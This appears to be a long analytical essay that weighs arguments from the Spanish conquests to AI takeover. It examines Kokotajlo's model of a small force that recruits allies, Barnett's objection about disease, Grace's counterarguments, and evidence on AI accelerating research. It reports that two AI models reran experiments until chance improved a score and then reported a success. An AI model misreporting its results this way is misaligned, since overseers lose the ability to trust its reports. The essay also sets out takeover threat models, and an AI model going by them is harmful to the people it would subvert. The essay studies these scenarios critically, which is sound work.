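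Holmes quotes Henrich as saying that humans owe their success to their ability to learn from others, "not to our raw brainpower". But learning from others is something brains do, and it is part of intelligence in the narrow sense. Humans and chimpanzees differ enormously in this ability, so Henrich's theory still includes an intelligence gap between the two species. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* adds that individual intelligence has a key role in building up culture. When comparing human societies, though, Henrich's theory supports Townsend's view that technology is not a measure of intelligence.

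### The Mapuche

Narváez's men knew a lot that was of little use in Florida. The Mapuche of southern Chile did not know how to fight the Spanish at first, but they had time to learn. They first fought Spaniards in 1536, and Pedro de Valdivia, the governor of Chile, did not start building towns in their country until 1550. The Mexica had only about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their city.

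By then a Mapuche boy called Lautaro had become Valdivia's captive and looked after his horses. He learned to ride, saw that horses and riders get tired, and escaped. In December 1553 the Mapuche destroyed the fort at Tucapel, and Valdivia rode there with about fifty horsemen. Lautaro sent in his squadrons one at a time. When the cavalry broke a squadron, its men withdrew to rough ground and a fresh squadron attacked, until the horses were exhausted. The Mapuche killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him. Two months later they defeated his successor on a steep hill by the sea, where some used nooses on long poles to pull riders out of the saddle.

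Later accounts may have embellished the details of Lautaro's plan. No Spaniard survived Tucapel to describe it, and Alonso de Ercilla's epic poem *La Araucana* later made Lautaro a hero. But over the following decades the Mapuche undoubtedly learned to capture and breed horses and to make saddles lighter than the Spanish ones, and they had a large cavalry by the end of the century. They also fought on foot in dense blocks with long pikes, a method that Hassig thinks the Mexica would have needed a long time to learn.

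In 1598 the Mapuche surprised and killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler of Vilcabamba in 1572. Within six years Spain had lost all its towns in the Mapuche heartland south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 it accepted the river as the frontier. The Mapuche remained independent until the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

The Mapuche had other advantages besides learning quickly. They had no emperor to take hostage and no capital to besiege, and a chief who made peace could speak only for his own followers. Their country was wet and thickly forested, and had too little silver to make a long war pay. The Incas had also failed to conquer them, before anyone in Chile had seen a horse, so politics and terrain must have mattered a good deal. Even so, the war went badly for the Mapuche for a long time. Lautaro died in battle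 in 1557, epidemics killed a great many people, and the Spanish held towns in Mapuche country for most of the next forty years.

Their long independence is therefore weak evidence of how well they learned. Their cavalry is much better evidence, because forests and the lack of an emperor can't explain how they learned to ride.

### The learning test

A people's inborn mental capacity can't change much in a generation, so if they close a gap within a generation of getting the chance to learn, the gap wasn't in mental capacity. The Mapuche learned to fight as cavalry that quickly, and Manco Inca was fighting on horseback within four years of the Spaniards' arrival in Cuzco. Amundsen likewise learned to use dog sleds, whereas a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn to read.

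Failing to use another people's technology is much weaker evidence about intelligence than succeeding. Norse settlers lived in Greenland for more than four centuries and had contact with the Inuit in the later part of that time, but according to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* they never adopted harpoons. A harpoon was probably little use to them without the rest of what the Inuit knew about hunting, and nobody infers that Scandinavians lack the intelligence to use one. Franklin's men spent two winters beside King William Island without learning to live there. For the same reason, we can't conclude anything about the Mexica's intelligence from their failure to fire a captured cannon.

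Passing the test is also limited evidence. Riding a horse is easier than domesticating one, and the Mapuche never produced their own steel or gunpowder, so we can't infer from their cavalry whether they would have invented what the Spanish brought. The test also can't detect a small difference in ability. If one people took thirty years to build a good cavalry and another would have taken twenty-eight, historians would never know, and the supply of horses might explain the difference anyway. But the test can rule out a gap so large that one side could never learn to use the other's tools, which is the kind of gap Sepúlveda claimed when he compared the Indians to monkeys.

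## Does the argument from Cortés to AI need an intelligence gap?

One can argue from Cortés to AI without claiming that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Mexica. In his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo explains the conquests by a modest lead in technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy. He thinks the skill came from experience rather than talent. He brings intelligence into his argument only when he turns to AI, in one bracketed sentence.

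### Three conquests and a model of takeover

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo wanted to rebut the view that an AI system could take over the world only with god-like intelligence or technology. On this view, a dangerous AI system would start out in some laboratory with very little money or equipment, and nothing else could make it stronger than the rest of the world combined. Elsewhere he calls this the China argument: China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so an AI system would have to be more capable than China.

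Kokotajlo's counterexamples are the conquistadors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. None of them had god-like technology or began with more strength than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that the same period would contain similar cases, and found Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander he had never heard of, after about twenty minutes of searching online.

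In 1506 Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan how to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. European ships had first sailed round Africa to reach it only eight years earlier. The ocean linked the richest regions in the world, and Portugal was a tiny state on the edge of Europe. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, plus local allies. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and Malacca, on the strait that leads to China, in 1511.

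Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. That year Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching the Mediterranean by that route. But the case is useful because it lacks several things that complicate the other two. Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic or, according to Kokotajlo, from a civil war. In several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better in some respects, but not dramatically so. Because Albuquerque fought many of his battles on land, Kokotajlo also doubts that better ships fully explain his success.

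They may explain more than he allows, because ships also helped Albuquerque survive defeats on land. An Indian army drove him out of Goa in May 1510, but he withdrew to his fleet and retook the city in November.

Kokotajlo concludes from the three cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources and knows very little about the region at first. It can even be fighting itself, as when Cortés had to defeat the men sent to arrest him. It needs better technology and cunning than the other side, "but not that much better".

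By "not that much better", Kokotajlo means that the advantage looked small on paper. In the discussion after his talk, he said that if he had seen only a list of the conquistadors' equipment, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size. The empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size. He explained that a takeover is a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, in which the conqueror defeats one rival, recruits allies from among the losers and onlookers, and uses them against the next. He agreed with a reader who compared this with wealth. The reader said that the richest people are good enough to stay on top of a business that can grow as large as the world allows, without being a million times cleverer or harder-working than average.

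A force of 500 that doubles after every victory has 128,000 members after eight victories, so it never needs to be stronger than everyone else at once. But it has to keep winning. If it has a 90% chance of winning each round, it has about a 43% chance of winning all eight. If it has a 60% chance each time, it has less than a 2% chance of winning all eight. A small edge in equipment is therefore enough only if it produces a large edge in battle, or if the force can lose a round and carry on. Steel and horses gave Cortés a large edge on open ground, and ships brought him more men, so he could carry on after a defeat.

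The force also needs people to recruit. Cortés found them because the Tlaxcalans and others already hated the Mexica. In a country without such divisions, his army would have had much more trouble growing.

Kokotajlo has a weaker answer to the suspicion that he picked three lucky men. He writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but he found Albuquerque by looking for another success, and looking for successes can't measure how common failures were. Asked about this after the talk, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Narváez's expedition was one of them. In an earlier comment on his essay, he had put the ratio at one or two failures for every success, which would still be a frightening success rate if the attackers were AI systems.

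### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés gives 500 local warriors everything his own men have, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. If he is right, the Spanish must have had some advantage besides their equipment.

But the missing factor could be something other than skill. The 500 warriors would have had no ships bringing them more horses and gunpowder, and many would have caught smallpox in 1520. They could not have claimed to speak for a powerful king across the sea, which Kokotajlo himself thinks may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. And they would have come from a town with old enemies, whereas the Spaniards could offer an alliance to almost anybody.

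It also isn't obvious that the warriors would have failed. In Hassig's account, the Tlaxcalans needed Cortés because his men could break up a massed formation. Five hundred Tlaxcalans who could do this themselves, backed by the whole Tlaxcalan army, might have been more dangerous to Tenochtitlan than Cortés was.

Something like the experiment happened in Hawaii. In 1790 Kamehameha, one of several rival chiefs, captured a small American ship with its guns and kept two foreign sailors, who taught his men to use them. By 1795 he ruled every major island except Kauai, whose king submitted in 1810. Some of his rivals had guns and foreign helpers too, and Hawaii was much smaller than Mexico. Kamehameha was also an outstanding commander, and Kokotajlo accepts that 500 warriors under such a leader might have succeeded. Still, the Hawaiian case suggests that local people with imported weapons could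 conquer their neighbours without a European in charge.

### Experience instead of talent

Kokotajlo's own "non-expert guess" is that the missing factor is strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors made very ambitious plans that worked. They knew how to win allies, when they could break their word, and how to talk their way out of fights they would have lost.

He thinks these men were cunning because they had practice. The Spanish had begun conquering the Canary Islands decades before they reached the Caribbean, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports since 1415, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that they were all exceptional commanders, because that would put too much inborn talent in one small region at one time. He never says that the Mexica or the Incas were less intelligent. He says that the conquistadors' advantage in cunning can't have been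 very large, since they were "only human".

An experience advantage explains some things that other theories don't. Diamond thinks literacy helped the Spanish by giving them a large stock of stories about how people behave. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk objected that Pizarro was illiterate, and that the Mexica had writing but still let Cortés kidnap their ruler. Writing also didn't protect European kings from ambushes. Pizarro was already in the Americas when Cortés conquered Mexico and could ask how it was done, whereas Atahualpa had nobody to ask.

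The evidence for superior cunning, as distinct from better information, is poor. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors knew which outrages the local people would tolerate, but Alvarado clearly didn't when he massacred the crowd at the festival in Tenochtitlan. Before reading the history books, Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning. Afterwards he marked the answer "unclear", because he couldn't tell how unreasonable their decisions had been given what they knew. He was more confident that the Aztecs had known less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spanish knew about theirs. His reading therefore supports a Spanish advantage in experience better than it supports the cunning that experience was meant to explain.

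Experience also helps only when the new case resembles the old ones. Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, but taking a chief hostage in Florida didn't help him. Experience helps less when the other side has just as much. The Portuguese had been fighting in Morocco for more than 150 years when a Moroccan army destroyed their invasion force in 1578 and killed their king. The Moroccans also had plenty of guns and cavalry, so this defeat doesn't isolate the effect of experience, but it is what Kokotajlo's theory would predict.

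### How intelligence comes back in

Kokotajlo recognises that no AI system has experience of taking over the world. If the conquistadors' advantage was experience, the analogy seems to break down. He suggests that although an AI would lack this experience, "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage".

This is the only place where the essay's argument relies on an intelligence gap, and the gap is between AI and humans. It is reasonable to guess that intelligence can replace experience, but the conquests provide no evidence for this, because on Kokotajlo's account the two sides were about equally intelligent and one had more experience. We would need a case in which the more intelligent side won despite having less experience.

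Whether it can do so probably depends on what the experience consists of. Some of what Pizarro learned from Cortés could have occurred to a clever person who had never heard of Mexico. Anyone who understands how an empire works can see that it is vulnerable to the capture of a ruler it depends on, and Atahualpa could have worked out that he needed armed guards. Other lessons are facts that nobody could deduce. A Mexica general could not have deduced how his men would react to their first cavalry charge, just as nobody can deduce that manioc contains cyanide. A more intelligent side might need fewer trials to learn such facts, but it would still need some.

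An AI system might also have more relevant experience than Kokotajlo supposes. Pizarro's knowledge of Mexico was second-hand, and AI systems likewise learn from a written record that includes most of what people have published about wars, coups and revolutions. But experience is an advantage only if the other side lacks it, and humans can read the same books. To have the advantage, an AI system would have to understand people better than they understand it, which could be true or false regardless of which is more intelligent.

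In a later comment, Kokotajlo said he had become fairly convinced of a stronger claim, that an AI system could take over the world if it exceeded our best minds by as much as they exceed average people. He thought the difference between the conquistadors and their victims was surely smaller than that. This argument doesn't work because he compares a difference in intelligence with one that was mostly in equipment and experience, and there is no common scale for the two. If he means only that the conquistadors' advantage in intelligence was smaller, he is surely right, but that advantage was close to zero and can't be why they won.

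Kokotajlo says that if he is wrong and the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. This is true only if nothing else replaces cunning in the explanation. If they won because of something an AI system would not have, the conclusion is weaker.

### Barnett's objection about disease

Soon after the essay appeared, Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued that historians attribute the conquests mainly to Old World diseases, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. He cited Africa, where people had immunity to those diseases. Europeans failed to conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. He wrote that if everybody around you is dying, you can just wait and then settle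 the land. On this view, arguments for worrying about AI should focus on whether it could engineer a pandemic.

Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if an epidemic had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been about a thousand times larger than the forces that conquered them, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, nobody understands what is happening, and the survivors may be blind or disabled. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had died.

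The figure they were arguing about is much too high for the years of the conquest. McCaa estimates that the death rate in Mexico in 1520 was between a tenth and a half, and it isn't certain that smallpox had reached Peru before Pizarro. Kokotajlo later made this point himself, guessing a death rate of about 50%, comparable to the Black Death. He predicted that small bands of adventurers had not taken over European states after the Black Death. He also noted that Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived. He has the stronger argument on whether disease was the main reason Tenochtitlan fell.

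However, the ratio of a thousand to one is also misleading. According to Kokotajlo's essay, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000, so the two armies may have been about the same size. When armies are evenly matched, losing a ruler or a few good commanders to smallpox can matter a lot.

The African comparison gives little support to either side. Malaria killed Europeans there, and sleeping sickness killed their horses, so disease protected African societies instead of weakening them. This shows that disease can cancel out other advantages, but not that it would have been enough for conquest without them.

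Barnett made two better points. One is that smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, and only the Spaniards prospered after the victory. The severe epidemics later in the century may help explain why Tlaxcala and its neighbours never took back control from a small number of foreigners.

His other point is logical. He accepted that small groups without much of an advantage sometimes take over large regions, but he rejected the claim that a small advantage is often sufficient by itself. The evidence supports him. Cortés had a technological lead, but he was also helped by the Aztec Empire's many resentful subjects, a neighbour at war with the empire, and ships that kept arriving.

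Kokotajlo responded by adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the essay. He later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. The first book he chose, Prescott's from the 1840s, convinced him that Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%, partly because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. But the account of him ruling in those months is Cortés's own, and Townsend and Restall both have good reasons for doubting it.

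He was probably right to drop the word "chaos", which fits Peru during its civil war but not Mexico in 1519. He should have replaced it with something about division, since Cortés and Pizarro each depended on people who wanted the ruling power to fall. As Kokotajlo said to Barnett, such people are easy to find in most periods of history, so the change would not have weakened his conclusion much.

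### Japan in the 1850s

Kokotajlo later added a contrasting case, Japan. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had kept most foreigners out for over two centuries and had nothing to match the American ships. It gave in the following year, but no foreign power conquered it, and within a few decades it had a modern army and navy. Kokotajlo doubts that the technology gap was any smaller than in Mexico. He thinks Japan survived because, with no experience gap, it had no disadvantage in cunning.

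The Japanese knew much more about their visitors than Moctezuma knew about his. Dutch merchants at Nagasaki had supplied the government with news from abroad for two hundred years, and warned it in 1852 that Perry was coming. Japan's leaders also knew that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War ten years earlier, so they could tell that fighting Perry would be a disaster and that a treaty would only give them time.

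But Japan differed from Mexico in other ways. Its people had lived with smallpox for a thousand years. They had worked iron for even longer and had made guns since the 1540s, so they were much better placed to copy Western weapons. Perry wanted a treaty and was not trying to conquer Japan. Japanese rebels overthrew the shogun's government in 1868, so Kokotajlo is wrong to say that Japan modernised without regime change. The rebels could do this without losing the country to foreigners partly because no foreign army was besieging the capital, whereas one had besieged Tenochtitlan.

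China's government had fought the British and lost, so it had more direct experience of Western power than Japan's did, yet it put off fundamental economic reform for about three decades longer. Knowing what the other side can do is evidently not enough if a government is unwilling or unable to act on that knowledge. Explaining the delay doesn't require supposing that the Chinese were less intelligent than the Japanese.

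Japan's survival supports Kokotajlo's view that a technology gap doesn't decide the outcome by itself. It also gives some hope, since people who know roughly what they are facing and have time to respond can survive an encounter with a much stronger opponent.

### Three versions of the argument

People who argue from Cortés to AI can mean three different things, and they need different evidence for each.

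| Version | Claim about the conquests | Is the claim true? | What it needs to show about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow intelligence | The Spanish won because they were better at learning, reasoning and planning | No; inherited tools, allies, disease and experience explain the victories | That AI will have better minds, and that better minds are enough to win; the conquests support neither |
| Wide intelligence | The Spanish won because they were better at achieving their goals by any means, including tools and allies | Yes, but mostly because the definition counts whatever helped them win | That AI will be better at achieving goals by any means, which includes getting tools and allies |
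| Small edge | A small force with a modest lead in technology and experience won by recruiting allies as it went | Largely, if we add that the empires were divided and that disease helped | That AI will have an edge of this kind and be able to recruit; it need not be more intelligent |

The first two versions are easy to confuse because both use the word "intelligence". Somebody might argue that the more intelligent side won in Mexico, counting ships and steel as part of intelligence, and that AI would win too because AI systems get higher scores than people in mathematics and coding. Both premises may be true, but the second uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at tasks like these, and that skill does not by itself provide a fleet or a neighbouring state willing to supply 100,000 soldiers.

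Critics who say that the Mexica were as intelligent as the Spanish refute the narrow version. They also expose the switch of meaning, since the wide version works only if its supporters show that AI will have the means as well as the mental ability. But they don't refute the small-edge version, because Kokotajlo agrees with them about the Mexica. Their point makes that version slightly more worrying, because if people of ordinary intelligence could bring down two empires with the right tools and allies at the right moment, AI systems no more intelligent than humans might be able to do something similar.

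An effective criticism of the small-edge version has to be about something other than the intelligence gap. Barnett's was, because he argued that the conquerors' decisive advantage was one that AI might not share. Another such criticism is that Kokotajlo gives little reason to think AI would have an advantage its opponents lacked. He suggests better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda. In the talk, he adds a rifle with a camera that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit. Human armies would want all of these too and could use AI to build them, whereas nobody would sell the Mexica horses.

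The hardest step may be going from ally to ruler. Kokotajlo expects a takeover to look more like one group of humans, with AI advisers, defeating another than like humans fighting robots. By the end, he writes, the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers. In Mexico, decades of immigration and a catastrophic fall in the native population helped the Spaniards take that step. An AI system that had helped its human allies win would need some other way to make them obey it.

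## Can intelligence quickly produce what the conquerors inherited?

Cortés and Pizarro brought steel, ships and gunpowder that other people had spent thousands of years developing. An AI system would start without such an advantage, because the humans it would have to defeat already have the best tools in the world. To gain a technological lead, it would have to invent things that humans had not, and do so before they caught up. How quickly it could do this depends on how much of the work of invention is thinking.

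### A genius in the Stone Age

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares two imaginary people: Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power came from the intelligence of everyone who lived between Alice and him. Grace infers that a machine only as smart as a human, with no other help, should do about as well as Alice. She estimates that human-level intelligence on its own achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

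She makes a similar argument about weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. She thinks it is therefore a mistake to expect a mind somewhat better than one person's to make better weapons than a whole society can. An AI system twice as smart as any human also would not get technology that was twice as good. It would add more than anyone else to the common stock of technology and could perhaps buy a larger share of it, but everyone else could buy from the same stock.

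The story of Alice and Bob shows how valuable accumulated culture is, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of modern humans with their ancestors. Neither shows how fast a better mind would add to that culture.

The hundred thousand workers are also a misleading measure of how much thinking the bomb required. Most of them built or ran the huge plants that separated uranium and made plutonium, and only a few thousand worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. A machine that replaced the scientists would have had to replace far fewer than a hundred thousand people. But it would still have needed the plants, because thinking alone could not produce the uranium or plutonium.

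Grace does not believe that AI would be in Alice's position. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with each other. If so, she says, they may be even better placed to compete with humans than comparing individual intelligence would suggest. She has a reservation about unwritten knowledge. A factory, for example, contains the work of its designers, and even its owner may be unable to explain how it all works.

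She also says that the amount of thinking matters. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Her argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system would quickly outdo humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a very large number of them could.

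### Does culture depend on intelligence?

Like Henrich, Grace thinks humans owe their power mainly to what they learn from one another. But chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* points out that the height of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and it still is. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in the same time, so some difference between the two species' minds must explain why only humans accumulated much culture.

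Henrich agrees that there is such a difference, but he doesn't think it was general cleverness. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he says that the human capacity for culture was "a specialized product of natural selection" and not a by-product of intelligence. He thinks genes and culture have influenced each other for more than a million years. When there was more worth learning, good learners had more surviving children, and a population of good learners could retain more knowledge.

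The online essay *Limits to Learning* goes further, claiming that humans have little or no advantage over chimpanzees in individual intelligence and that evolution simply gave humans a drive to imitate. This is hard to believe of adults, and even if it were true, human and chimpanzee minds would still differ, since a drive to imitate is a feature of a mind.

So a change in minds did come before steel, but long before it. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. They lived in small, scattered groups without writing, and when somebody died, anything they had not taught others was lost. The history of our species is therefore poor evidence that better minds produce better technology quickly. It may also be a poor guide to AI, which would not face most of those obstacles.

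### Working at the scale of a society

Each engineer takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Once a company has trained an AI system, however, it can copy the system, with everything it has learned, onto as many computers as it can afford. The copies can also work faster than people. One reader replied to Grace that an AI system only as smart as a human, but much faster, might be more like a civilisation than a person.

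Suppose 100,000 copies of a system could think as well as a good scientist and ten times as fast. Together they would do a million years of thinking every year. A hundred thousand people working for three years, roughly the size of the Manhattan Project, put in 300,000 years of work. The copies could match that in under four months if all of it were thinking. These numbers are invented, but they show why Grace's point about individuals doesn't settle the question. She says only something on the scale of a society will achieve what a society can, and software can reach that scale by copying.

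A hundred thousand copies of an AI might be less useful than a hundred thousand different people. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, argues that new ideas come from a "collective brain" of many people who know different things. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Somebody tends to find an idea once its ingredients are available, so an extra genius may only bring it forward by a few years. Copies with identical training might also keep having the same idea.

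Muthukrishna also argues there is reason to expect more from AI, because language models are trained on so much text that they can find connections no single person could hold in their head. Some people object that the models only recombine existing ideas, but he replies that this is how humans come up with new ones.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while they estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing more than twentyfold a year. If that growth continued until AI was doing as much research as humans, total research effort would then rise sharply. At ten times the normal speed, the progress made in the sixty-six years between the first powered flight and the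 first Moon landing would take less than seven.

This is a forecast of effort, and it is less clear how much technology that effort would produce. If a field needs ten years of experiments, adding a million researchers may not speed it up much. By late 2026, AI systems doing actual research had provided some evidence on this, and the results varied widely between fields.

### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models.

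For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of well-known conjectures would still be open after 100 years. At that rate, we would expect mathematicians to resolve an average of about a third of a problem from a list of 100 in six months. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts used a different list, which it warns is probably biased. But mathematicians had never before resolved more than four problems from djbinder's own list in a year.

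On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from a model it had set to work on about 4,000 open problems. The model failed on most of the problems, which no one else had solved either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions, and that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, so they didn't require an artificial society.

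Grace allowed for something like this in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, however many people work on it. The first AI system that can is only slightly better than the best human, yet it is ahead of all of humanity. Her Manhattan Project argument applies to work that many people can divide among themselves, but not to work that depends entirely on how good the best mind is.

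The AI systems still relied heavily on accumulated culture. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he has several times used the trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as possible. The model inherited the trick, as Cortés inherited steel, but found uses for it that nobody else had found.

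Proving a theorem is also a long way from building a weapon. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them, and gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because checking a proof doesn't require building anything. *Limits to Learning* makes the same point about Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI lab DeepMind, overtook centuries of human experience in a few days because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. A program can't practise curing cancer this way because it lacks the rules by which the body works.

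### AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine, because researchers have to run experiments but can run them on computers, and some take only minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days trying to make a small language model train faster. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Andrej Karpathy, whose project it was, said he had not found these improvements himself.

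AI systems have had more trouble inventing a new method from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips and asked for a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's failed to improve performance. A more generous assessment gives Sol 35%, but it ignores how much Sol's technique slowed training.

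Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the result as a success. This is a serious weakness in an inventor, because an AI system that misjudges or misreports which of its ideas work will waste a great deal of time building on bad ones.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still didn't fully match it. So on this task, the models had trouble carrying out the idea even when they had it. This fits Grace's worry about unwritten knowledge. But this is only one task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

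AI can speed up research without doing all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in November. METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI, reports that people still played an important part by setting priorities and judging which results to pursue.

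Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about how much AI has contributed to its progress. In October it said that AI had not significantly sped up its work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer in late November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains.

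Things may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or the statements may be about different kinds of help. The October statement deserves more weight because it relied on an index the company had tracked over time, while the November one was a remark in an interview. But even if METR's doubling spread to every field and stayed at that level, a century of progress would still take fifty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires at least a tenfold increase in fields where experiments are much slower.

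### Experiments, materials and factories

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *t* of the time a project needs, and that AI thinks *s* times as fast as people. If everything else takes as long as before, then

how many times faster the project goes = 1 / ((1 − t) + t/s)

If AI thinks a thousand times as fast as people do, a project that was half thinking will go only about twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as it did. A project that was 90% thinking will go almost ten times as fast. Faster thinking alone could therefore produce a century of progress in a decade only if thinking accounts for at least 90% of the time that invention now takes. That is plausible for mathematics but not for most engineering or medicine. If doctors need two years to see whether a drug slows a disease, a faster mind will still have to wait two years.

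The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Karpathy's agent tested about 680 changes that didn't help. A researcher who could tell in advance which 20 would work could have skipped the rest. DeepMind's AlphaFold did something like this for proteins, by predicting shapes that often took biologists months to work out in the laboratory. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment over about fifty years.

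*Limits to Learning* argues that this dependence on data will always hold AI back. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had the budget to keep building rockets that failed until they had learned enough to succeed. An AI system with an unprecedented plan would also have to fail a few times, and people would notice. This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would get everything right the first time, but it is less convincing about how many failures an AI system would need, since that depends on how much the system can work out from the data people already have.

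The essay's own examples suggest that thinking alone can sometimes achieve a lot. To show that useful ideas are hard to find, however intelligent you are, it asks why Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase and why generations of Romans did their sums without anything like our numerals. But neither invention needed new materials or a laboratory, so for centuries people lacked only the idea. There are probably ideas like that now, and a better mind might find some of them quickly.

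Nate Soares gave a more ambitious example in a very short reply to Grace's essay, writing that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and follows them to assemble proteins. Soares seems to mean that nature has already built tiny, programmable factories, and that we can't make them produce whatever we like mainly because we don't know what instructions to give. A mind that did know could use these factories without having to build its own first.

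Soares is right that such machines are possible, and his example shows that human technology is not yet close to its limits. But it doesn't show that thinking is enough to master them. Evolution arrived at ribosomes by trial and error over a very long time, and nobody knows how many experiments a designer would need to go beyond what cells already make. If a few hundred would do, Soares is right in practice as well, but if it takes a few million, an AI system would need many laboratories and a lot of time.

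Grace expects some things to have more room for improvement than others. Forks, for instance, are already about as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. She thinks there is more room in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent. This applies to weapons, so even a modest improvement in them could matter.

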